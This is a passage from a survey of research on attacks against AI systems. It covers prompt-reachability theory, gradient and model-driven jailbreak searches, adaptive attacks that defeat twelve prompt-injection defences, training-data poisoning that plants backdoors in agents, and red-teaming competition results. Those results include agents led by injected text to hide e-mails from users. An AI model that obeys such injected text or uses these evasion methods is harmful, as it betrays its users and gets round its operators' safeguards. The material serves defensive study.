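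Earlier in 2023, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues had analysed controllability in *Taming AI Bots*, but only for meaningful sentences. They defined a meaning as a set of sentences that count as equivalent, and argued that a well-trained chatbot can reach any meaning, though perhaps with small probability. Under further conditions, it can do so almost certainly, given enough time and memory. They concluded that an adversary could steer such a chatbot anywhere, but that designers could add safeguards to keep it away from undesirable states, much as a robot's path planner avoids obstacles. But an attacker can also write gibberish, and Soatto and colleagues acknowledge that their theory cannot predict which states the chatbot can then reach. Bhargava and colleagues therefore dropped the restriction to meaningful sentences.

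### Outputs within reach of ten tokens

Bhargava and colleagues tested three openly available models, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b (the numbers are billions of weights). They paired snippets of Wikipedia articles with single-token targets. For each pair, a program searched for a prompt that would steer the model to the target when placed before the snippet. It first built prompts of up to three tokens, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeping the best. If that failed, it tried prompts of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, using the model's gradient to suggest which tokens to swap, a technique borrowed from a general-purpose search for jailbreaks. The table gives the share of targets the program reached with ten tokens or fewer.

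| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the article | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model rated likeliest | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Any token, drawn evenly from the vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

Some of the tokens the model had rated least likely became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets that were sampled evenly and that the program reached, prompt length hardly depended on the target's original rank.

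These percentages are minimums. When the program found a prompt, the target was reachable, but when it failed, a better search might still have succeeded. Showing that an output is out of reach takes a proof, which Bhargava and colleagues give for a single attention layer, the part of a language model in which tokens exchange information. Each token's new representation is a weighted average of contributions from all the tokens, and a prompt of k tokens can contribute only a limited amount. If the existing text pulls the result away from the target by more than kγ, where γ is a number computed from the weights, the text and a limit on the size of the prompt's token vectors, no prompt of that length can cancel the pull. This bound weakens as prompts get longer. A full model stacks many such layers with non-linear steps in between, and the researchers describe extending the analysis to it as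 an open problem.

An operator cannot assume that an output is out of reach because the model almost never produces it. As with error rates, the average over the prompts people happen to send can be low even if a single prompt works. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, which gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible four-token prompts. If just one of them produced a certain output, people sending four-token prompts at random would practically never see it. For the smaller models, the gradient search took about two minutes per target on one graphics processor. Outputs that were already likely did not need long prompts, but for other outputs, the prior probability was a poor guide to the prompt length needed.

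The experiments date from 2023 and targeted single tokens that were not particularly harmful, so they do not show how hard it is to get a complete forbidden answer from a current model trained to refuse.

### Estimating reachability by sampling

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit published by Apple, measures how much control an ordinary user has over a model. It draws prompts at random, whereas Bhargava and colleagues searched for them. It models a conversation as a control process that starts from some opening text. The user makes a request, the model replies, and a program scores the reply, for formality, for example. The user can then send feedback and the model tries again. The reachable set contains the scores that some sequence of user inputs can produce after a given number of turns. In the experiments, a score counted as controllable if it was reachable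 from at least 90% of openings.

Their method treats the model as a black box. The tester decides how to draw the user's inputs, runs the conversation m times and records which categories of output appear. Suppose there are N categories and the tester is willing to ignore any with a probability below p. One run misses a given category of probability p or more with a chance of at most 1 − p, so m independent runs all miss it with a chance of at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one of the N categories is therefore at most N(1 − p)^m. Keeping this below δ requires

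$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}$$

Also, m must be at least N. Cheng and colleagues suggest using two categories, safe and unsafe, when finer ones would need too many samples. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a tester who ignores behaviour rarer than 1 in 100 needs 368 samples, and one who ignores only behaviour rarer than 1 in a million needs about 3.7 million. The formula does not depend on the model's size or how the model works, and it resembles the statistical bounds that safety engineers put on failure rates.

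If all 368 replies are safe, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 prompts drawn in the same way lead to an unsafe reply. Cheng and colleagues state that the guarantee does not transfer to another distribution of inputs. Elsewhere they call a target that never appeared in the samples "unreachable" with the stated confidence, but their theorem shows only that inputs from the sampled distribution reach it with a probability below p.

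An attacker need not draw prompts from the tester's distribution. In the earlier example, where one four-token prompt in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ works, a tester sampling such prompts uniformly at random would need about 7 × 10¹⁹ samples to be 95% confident of seeing the output. A tester could instead draw prompts from an attack program, and Cheng and colleagues mention adversarial inputs as a possible use of their method. The guarantee would then cover prompts from that program, but not prompts from an attacker who uses a different one.

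### How well ordinary users can steer

Cheng and colleagues found control "surprisingly fragile" for the kind of use they sampled. They tested three small language models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. When users asked for a text of a given formality without giving examples, none was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples in the request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable and SmolLM3-3B did not.

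Success on one task did not predict success on another. When asked for sentences with a given average word length, Gemma3-4B was reliable over 61% of the range and Qwen3-4B over only 7%. But when asked for an even or an odd number, Qwen3-4B was perfectly controllable and Gemma3-4B was not.

Feedback often didn't help. In one conversation, the user asked Qwen3-4B for a story that was 96.31% formal. The first reply scored 99.72%, so the user told the model it was too formal and gave both numbers. The next three replies scored between 99.62% and 99.64%, and the fifth repeated an earlier reply word for word.

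In the Qwen family, the share of formality levels that users could reach rose steadily with model size, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. But even the 14-billion-weight model missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for picking levels at random. All these models are small by current standards, so the results may understate how well operators can steer the best ones.

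The difference between being able to produce an output and producing it on request was clearest in image generators. Two of them, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced the whole range of colour saturation levels when prompted for specific ones, but the level requested had almost no effect on the level produced (the correlation was below 0.1).

### Prompts that bring out rare behaviour

Sampling does not settle whether a prompt can bring out behaviour rarer than the tester's cut-off. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions, for any behaviour a model shows with non-zero probability, there is a prompt that brings it out.

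They treat the model as a mixture of two components, one well behaved and one ill behaved, with the ill-behaved one having a small weight α. It is as if the model were continuing a text by one of two authors and had to work out from the text so far which of them was writing. Each ill-behaved sentence in the prompt is evidence for the bad author. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of that author are multiplied by how much likelier the bad author was to write the sentence than the good one. If the logarithm of this ratio averages at least β per sentence, n sentences raise the odds from about α to about αe^(βn) or more. The number of sentences that is enough to make the model misbehave comes to

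$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

where ϵ is how close the model's average behaviour must come to the level set for the ill-behaved component, on a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

Wolf and colleagues suggested possible values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β, based on experiments on Llama models. If log(1/α) is 20, the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of about 2 in a billion. With β = 10 and ϵ = 0.01, the formula gives a length of (20 + 4.6 + 1.4)/10 = 2.6 sentences. Further training that made the behaviour a thousand times rarer without changing β would add only 0.7 of a sentence, because the length depends on the logarithm of α.

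The same approach can estimate how much longer some common defences make the prompt an attacker needs. Standing instructions to behave well lengthen it roughly in proportion to their own length. Generating a thousand replies and choosing the best-behaved one adds 0.7 of a sentence in the example above. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text and count as evidence for the good author, so the attacker has to write more in total than in a single prompt.

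Nobody knows how to extract a model's ill-behaved component, so to test the theory Wolf and colleagues made a stand-in by training a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to show the bad side of a trait such as agreeableness. They then sampled sentences from the copy and gave them to the original model as a prompt. The original began to misbehave after about three sentences, as their fitted values predicted, and standing instructions delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before its training on human feedback. They conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger with a prompt.

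The theorem's assumptions already contain much of its conclusion. Consider a chatbot that ignores its prompt and insults the user once in a million replies. No prompt can make the insult more frequent. The theorem does not cover this chatbot, because it requires a component that behaves badly on average after *every* prompt, and a model that gives more weight to that component as bad sentences accumulate. A model that could disregard bad sentences in its prompt, or return to good behaviour in the middle of a bad text, might also fall outside it. Wolf and colleagues leave open how closely real models resemble such mixtures. Their result is a reason to distrust the rarity of a behaviour as a defence, but it does not prove that prompts can elicit every rare behaviour of a given model.

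### Hard to steer and easy to push off course

To control a model precisely, an operator must be able to find, with reasonable effort, a prompt for each possible conversation that produces one particular kind of output. An attacker needs only one conversation and one prompt that lead to any output outside the acceptable set S. A model can therefore easily be vulnerable to attack even if an operator can't control it precisely.

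The attacker also benefits from writing second. The operator usually writes the standing instructions before knowing what users or web pages will add, so those instructions have to work with any later text. The attacker writes against instructions that are already fixed, and can often try again.

With the image generators, someone who wanted a picture with exactly 30% saturation had little chance of getting it by asking. But if the operator had forbidden pictures above 90% saturation, someone who wanted to break that rule could have kept requesting pictures until one exceeded the limit.

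## Laboratory attacks and the record of failed defences

In the laboratory, researchers usually look for attacks by optimisation, improving an input step by step as a training program improves a model's weights.

### How a search finds an attack

The attacker first defines a loss, a number that falls as an input gets closer to the attacker's goal. For a picture, this could be the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, so that the label changes when the loss drops below zero. The attacker then alters the picture, keeps the changes that lower the loss, and repeats.

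If the attacker has the weights, the gradient shows which way to alter each pixel. One step is enough against a linear classifier, because its gradient is the same everywhere. The gradient of a deep network differs from point to point, so the attacker takes many small steps:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x_t))\big)$$

Here x_t is the picture after t steps, L is the loss and η is the size of a step. If a step takes the picture outside the permitted set Φ(x), Π replaces it with the nearest picture inside. The method is called projected gradient descent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that programs of this kind, which need little computation, break defences for image classifiers far more effectively than people can.

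Attacks on language models need a different search, because a word cannot change by 2%. A common loss for jailbreaks is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, s, y_{<t})$$

where x is the forbidden request, s is extra text that the attacker may change, and y₁ to y_T are the opening tokens of an answer that complies. The loss is low when the model is likely to start complying. The program then uses the gradient to choose which tokens of s to swap, as in the experiments of Bhargava and colleagues. One well-known version runs 500 rounds of 512 trials, or 256,000 queries, to find a text of 20 tokens.

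Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on language models unreliable and mostly used other kinds of search. In one, a language model rewrites the most promising attempts so far, the program tries the new versions on the target, and another model scores the results from 1 to 10. Their reinforcement-learning attack also adjusts the attacking model's weights to make it better at writing attacks. The researchers checked the attacks by hand because the scores can be misleading. In one test, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence.

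The attacker makes the attack adaptive by adding a term to the loss that penalises inputs for triggering the defence. The search then favours inputs that fool both the model and the defence. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that attacks with such a penalty reduced the share of jailbreaks that existing detectors caught to nearly zero.

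### Adversarial training

Developers can run the same search during training. In 2018 Madry and colleagues wrote this defence as a problem with two nested parts, as *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, recounts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in \Phi(x)} \ell(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights and ℓ is the training loss. The inner part looks for the change to each training picture that raises the loss most. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with several steps of projected gradient descent. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. With a ten-step attack, training takes around ten times as much computation as usual.

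Adversarial training seems to have lasted as a defence because it searches for new attacks as the model changes. According to Nasr and colleagues, training on a fixed collection of attacks, or on weak ones, soon fails against an adaptive attacker. They say that image models have gained meaningful robustness only when the search for attacks was part of training, and only against the kinds of change used in that search.

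Researchers measure progress by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still labels correctly under attack. The public leaderboard RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings with ordinary models. The table gives averages for the three rankings that limit the change to each colour value separately. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

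| Pictures and permitted change | Models | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy lost, compared with a similar undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison, from 2024, labelled 93.6% of the pictures correctly without an attack and 75.28% under attack. The best ordinary model labelled 99.5% correctly without an attack. Changing each colour value by at most 3% of its range was therefore enough to make the robust model mislabel about one in five of the pictures it had got right. These are tiny pictures with ten possible labels, and researchers have worked on the problem for more than a decade.

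*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes a network with a slightly higher claimed robust accuracy, 76.63% on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training. Because the network's computations include a random element, its developers tested it with a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random runs. The figure comes from their own test, and such figures have often fallen when others repeated the test.

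Robustness to one kind of change is also a poor predictor of robustness to others. *Auto-ART* cites a study by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. The models did worse than random guessing when scored on the most damaging attack for each picture.

### Defences that failed under re-testing

Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples in 2017. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to a few levels, a very small change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attacker's search stalls. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them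 by using a smooth approximation of the rounding when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. Madry's adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not depend on a useless gradient.

Defenders then began to test their own work with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) broke thirteen defences that their designers had already tested this way. In the same year, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models and found that the published robustness figures were often more than 10 percentage points too high, according to *Auto-ART*.

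The pattern continued with language models. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight of the prompt-injection defences they attacked, with attack success rates above 50%. These counts are a reason to distrust a designer's own figures, but they do not show what share of all defences would fail, because researchers choose which ones to re-test.

### Twelve defences for language models

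Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions ran the largest re-test of this kind for language models. In October 2025 they reported attacks on 12 defences of four types, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Unless another measure is given, the attack success rate in the automated tests below is the share of targets on which the attack eventually worked.

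Three of the defences change the prompt. One repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, to keep the model on that task, and another adds protective text that a program has optimised against known jailbreaks. In the headline results for all three, the attacks succeeded on more than 95% of targets.

Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. One is MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 model trained to ignore injected instructions. Attacks on it succeeded 2% of the time in its developers' report and 96% of the time under the new search. The attacks on the other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, succeeded every time. Many of the inputs that broke these defences imitated messages from the system's operator.

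Four of the defences are filters, separate models that look for suspicious text. When the filters protected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded on at least 90% of targets against three of them and on 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have stopped much legitimate text. The filters already blocked a good deal of legitimate text. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its tasks without a defence and only 39% with PIGuard.

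The last two defences depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word to repeat and treats the input as dangerous if the model fails. The attackers found texts that let the model repeat the word but still replaced the user's task with theirs, with over 80% accuracy on the substituted task. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. With one model, attackers succeeded on 76% of targets when they knew nothing about MELON, and on 95% when they knew how it worked and used text that made the agent act differently in the second run.

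Spotlighting, the remaining prompt defence, shows how a static test differs from an adaptive one. It separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers and instructs the model to give the trusted text more weight. Nasr and colleagues tested it in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent does tasks such as sorting messages and booking travel while reading text that an attacker may have planted. Each of their 80 test cases paired a user's task with an attacker's. The static attack was a standard text supplied with AgentDojo, and the adaptive search could send up to 800 queries per case.

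| Model | Static attack, no defence | Static attack, Spotlighting | Adaptive search, no defence | Adaptive search, Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |

When Spotlighting was used with MetaSecAlign, the static attack succeeded on 1% of targets and the search on 99%. The 1% is due more to MetaSecAlign's own training than to Spotlighting, since the same static attack succeeded on 28% of targets when Spotlighting was used with Gemini. The successful texts usually presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task, and Spotlighting did nothing to stop this. An agent that pays close attention to the user's request may then carry out the attacker's task to fulfil that request.

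GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. The static attack never worked on it, with or without Spotlighting, and the adaptive search worked on fewer than half of the targets when Spotlighting was on. Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget would raise this figure, but they did not test that.

They also held a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see what the agent did with each text and revise it. They beat every challenge and produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting. The success rate was often tiny. With Spotlighting on, 0.9% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini at a medium reasoning setting, and 0.4% at a low one. The earlier arithmetic on repeated attempts suggests that such low rates offer little protection against many attackers.

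The automated search and the competition had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 20 of them (69%), and the competition's participants collectively succeeded in all 29. If the researchers had relied on the search alone, the other nine scenarios would have looked secure.

Testing can prove that a defence fails but not that it is secure, as Nasr and colleagues point out. A long series of failed attacks by skilled people who know the defence is better evidence of security than a short one, but nobody knows how to convert it into a probability that the next attack will fail.

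Their study excludes systems that fix an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such systems suit only some tasks.

Some developers have still not adopted stronger tests. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) found that the developers of three recent defences for web-browsing agents had tested them against a narrow range of adaptive attacks or none. A developer's adaptive test may also be too weak. Attacks on JBShield, a jailbreak detector that reads a model's internal activity, had a 0% success rate in its developers' adaptive test, but *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) evaded it with a search that targeted the detector's scores.

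### A superhuman Go program with a findable weakness

The board game Go is a useful test of whether these models may be easy to manipulate because they are not yet good enough at their tasks, since programs have played it far better than people for years. Go programs also seem easy to defend, because the attacker can only make legal moves and a program can become harder to exploit without becoming worse at the game.

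KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their program could run the copy's network on any position but could not read its weights. It won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, and an improved version could beat KataGo even at 10 million.

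The attacking program plays Go so poorly that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around a smaller group. KataGo's network misjudges such rings and lets the attacker capture them, although people can easily learn to avoid the mistake. One of the researchers learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already made the first, by starting a small fraction of the program's practice games from positions with rings. The repaired KataGo defended well against the original attack, but after further training against the December 2023 version, the attacker won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The developer added positions from the new attacks, and another attacker still won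 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also found an attack without rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then runs into a rule against repeating positions. After training that used 6% as much computation as KataGo's, this attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it was less effective when KataGo searched more deeply.

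The second repair alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. This made KataGo harder to beat but not secure. The final version beat all the earlier attackers most of the time, but the ninth attacker still won 42% of games against it when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train that version, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

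The third repair changed the type of network, to test whether that was the source of the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore misjudge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. An attacker adapted to this program won 78% of games against it.

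Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People hardly notice the differences between them, but what the defended programs learned from one variation did not carry over to the next. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and they suggest that training against a large enough variety of attacks might one day protect against all of them. Finding that variety took much more computation. In the nine-round repair, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender.

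KataGo shows that a system can be very skilled on average and still be insecure. Skill and security may nevertheless be related. For example, a stronger language model might be harder to manipulate than a weaker one.

### Poisoned documents and growing models

Attackers who tamper with training data must plant their material before the model is trained, rather than search for an input afterwards, and hope that it has an effect among a vast amount of ordinary text. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. For a large model this is an enormous amount, so larger models seemed somewhat better protected.

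Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training text.

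The same pattern appeared when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. In the fine-tuning experiment, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones they needed.

A backdoor that produces gibberish is easy to plant and measure but of little use to an attacker. The study also did not test whether backdoors planted during the first stage of training would survive the later stages, in which developers turn a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

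Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor through all the training stages. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker. In one version, the trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths can occur naturally on the company's machines, so the attacker need not plant anything once the agent is in use.

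After all the training, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts containing such a path, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. This measure is generous, since 92.7% is compatible with an average success rate as low as 8% per try. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model reached only 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never ran the command without the trigger.

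Documents that stated the link between trigger and command in plain prose worked much better than imitation conversations that demonstrated it. Such documents are also harder for a filter to recognise. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers restrict and check an agent's actions before it carries them out, because they cannot guarantee clean training data.

Together, the two studies do not show that 250 documents can take over an agent. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues used about 100 million poisoned tokens, while the 250 documents in the earlier study contained about 420,000. When they reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, with the rare string as the trigger, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, a result from a single training run. Nobody has yet measured how the number of documents needed for such a backdoor changes with model size at the scale of the leading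 commercial models.

### Whether researchers assume too strong an attacker

Defenders can reply that laboratory attackers have access and budgets that real attackers lack, which is often true for image classifiers. As noted in the discussion of threat models, few real attackers can make a slight change to every pixel, so a robust accuracy of 75% is a poor predictor of how often someone will fool a deployed camera.

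The reply is weaker for language models, because the search by Nasr and colleagues worked without access to the weights. Among the targets on which it succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence. Anyone with an account could send that many in a few hours.

However, the search received a lot of feedback, including the agent's responses and, when attacking a filter, the filter's confidence. Someone who plants text on a web page usually cannot see how a stranger's agent responds to it. But the attacker could test the text on a copy of the same product and plant it only once it works, unless the provider notices the testing and closes the account.

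Nasr and colleagues defend large computing budgets on principle. They wanted to find out whether each defence works, and security researchers have long assumed an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power. Cryptography also relies on attacks needing a lot of computation, but the amount needed is beyond any existing technology. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can overcome in 24 hours doesn't offer that kind of security.

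This argument is right about defences that claim to stop attacks, but many operators only want attacks to take more effort than they are worth. For them, a defence that fails after 50 queries may be better than none, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. The benefit depends on whether each attacker has to repeat the work. The new attack on the nine-round version of KataGo took hundreds of days of processor time to train, but once somebody had found the original ring attack, people could learn to play it by hand.

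Poisoning faces a different practical obstacle, because most of what an attacker writes on the web never reaches a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimated that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of getting through collection and filtering. At that rate, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to land 250 documents. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and describes this as feasible with automated commenting.

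## Attack competitions, expert testing and incidents in real use

In an attack competition, organisers offer prizes to anyone who can make a model break its rules, and record every attempt. Participants choose their own methods, and the models face similar tasks. According to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), competitions help show what dedicated attackers can do to models that already resist known attacks.

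### Two competitions with different rules

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios in which an agent had simulated tools and a policy to follow. In one, participants tried to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun when it had information that its user was 14. Participants could attack directly, by typing into the chat, or indirectly, by planting instructions in material the agent would read, such as a log file. The indirect method is also called prompt injection.

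Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time on average and direct ones 5.7%. The choice of goals does not explain this difference, because for forbidden actions alone the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Gray Swan reports success rates of 1.47% to 6.49% across models, and every model failed repeatedly. The organisers later replayed a selection of 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models. A single attack made models break their policies in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and ten attacks made most models do so in nearly all of them.

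A later competition, also run by Gray Swan, covered only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The participants also had to hide the attack from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent e-mails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing e-mail in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks an e-mail about an important deadline as read and gives the user an ordinary-looking summary that leaves that e-mail out. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of these also met the other requirements, such as concealment.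 The published rates count only attempts that met every requirement, so they understate how often the agents carried out the harmful action.

The figures cannot show whether agents became more secure between the two competitions, because the models and scenarios were different. Participants could talk back and forth with the agent in 2025, but had only one planted text and one turn in 2026. The rates also have different denominators. In 2026 participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it to the judges, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. In 2025 successes were 3.4% of all attempts, but the paper gives an overall average of 12.7%, which is presumably not a share of all attempts.

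Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because participants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would have to find these things out. But the bound is not strict, because more skilled attackers might succeed more often than these participants did.

Stronger models were not reliably harder to manipulate. Models with higher scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, had slightly lower attack success rates, but with only 13 models the correlation of −0.31 could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored about 85% on the test, yet their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues think that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

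They also replayed successful attacks on the other models. The 44 attacks in their sample that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who breaks the most robust model may therefore be able to break several others with little extra work.

Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models. In October 2026, Kahn reported a new version with $300,000 in prizes (*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

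### Repeated attempts

Low success rates add up over repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,000.

Attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are harder than others and variations on a failed text often fail for the same reason. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios. If they had spread these evenly, each scenario would have had about 324 attempts, and at 0.5% per independent attempt about 7 scenarios would have remained unbroken. In fact 24 did. (Participants did not spread their attempts evenly, which may account for part of the difference.)

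Tests that count repeated attempts show the same thing. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts with very strong attacks. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes rates for 1 and 15 attempts on newer models. The last column of the table shows the rate for repeated attempts that would follow from the one-attempt rate if attempts were independent.

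| Model | Attempts | Success in one attempt | Success within all attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

In all four cases, assuming that attempts are independent overstates the attacker's chances, because the easy targets are broken early, leaving the harder ones for later attempts. The overstatement is largest for 100 attempts.

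The same assumption can understate attackers' chances when they learn from one another or from their own successes. In the 2026 competition, successes against several models began to rise faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found effective strategies and reused them. One participant wrote a template that presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can also send such a template to thousands of people who use the same agent, and needs to succeed only a few times.

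The rate at which single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also depended heavily on the attacks used. It was 0.5% across everything participants tried, 2.5% when Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had already worked on some model, and 4.7% with the very strong attacks in the table.

### Expert tests of safeguards against jailbreaks

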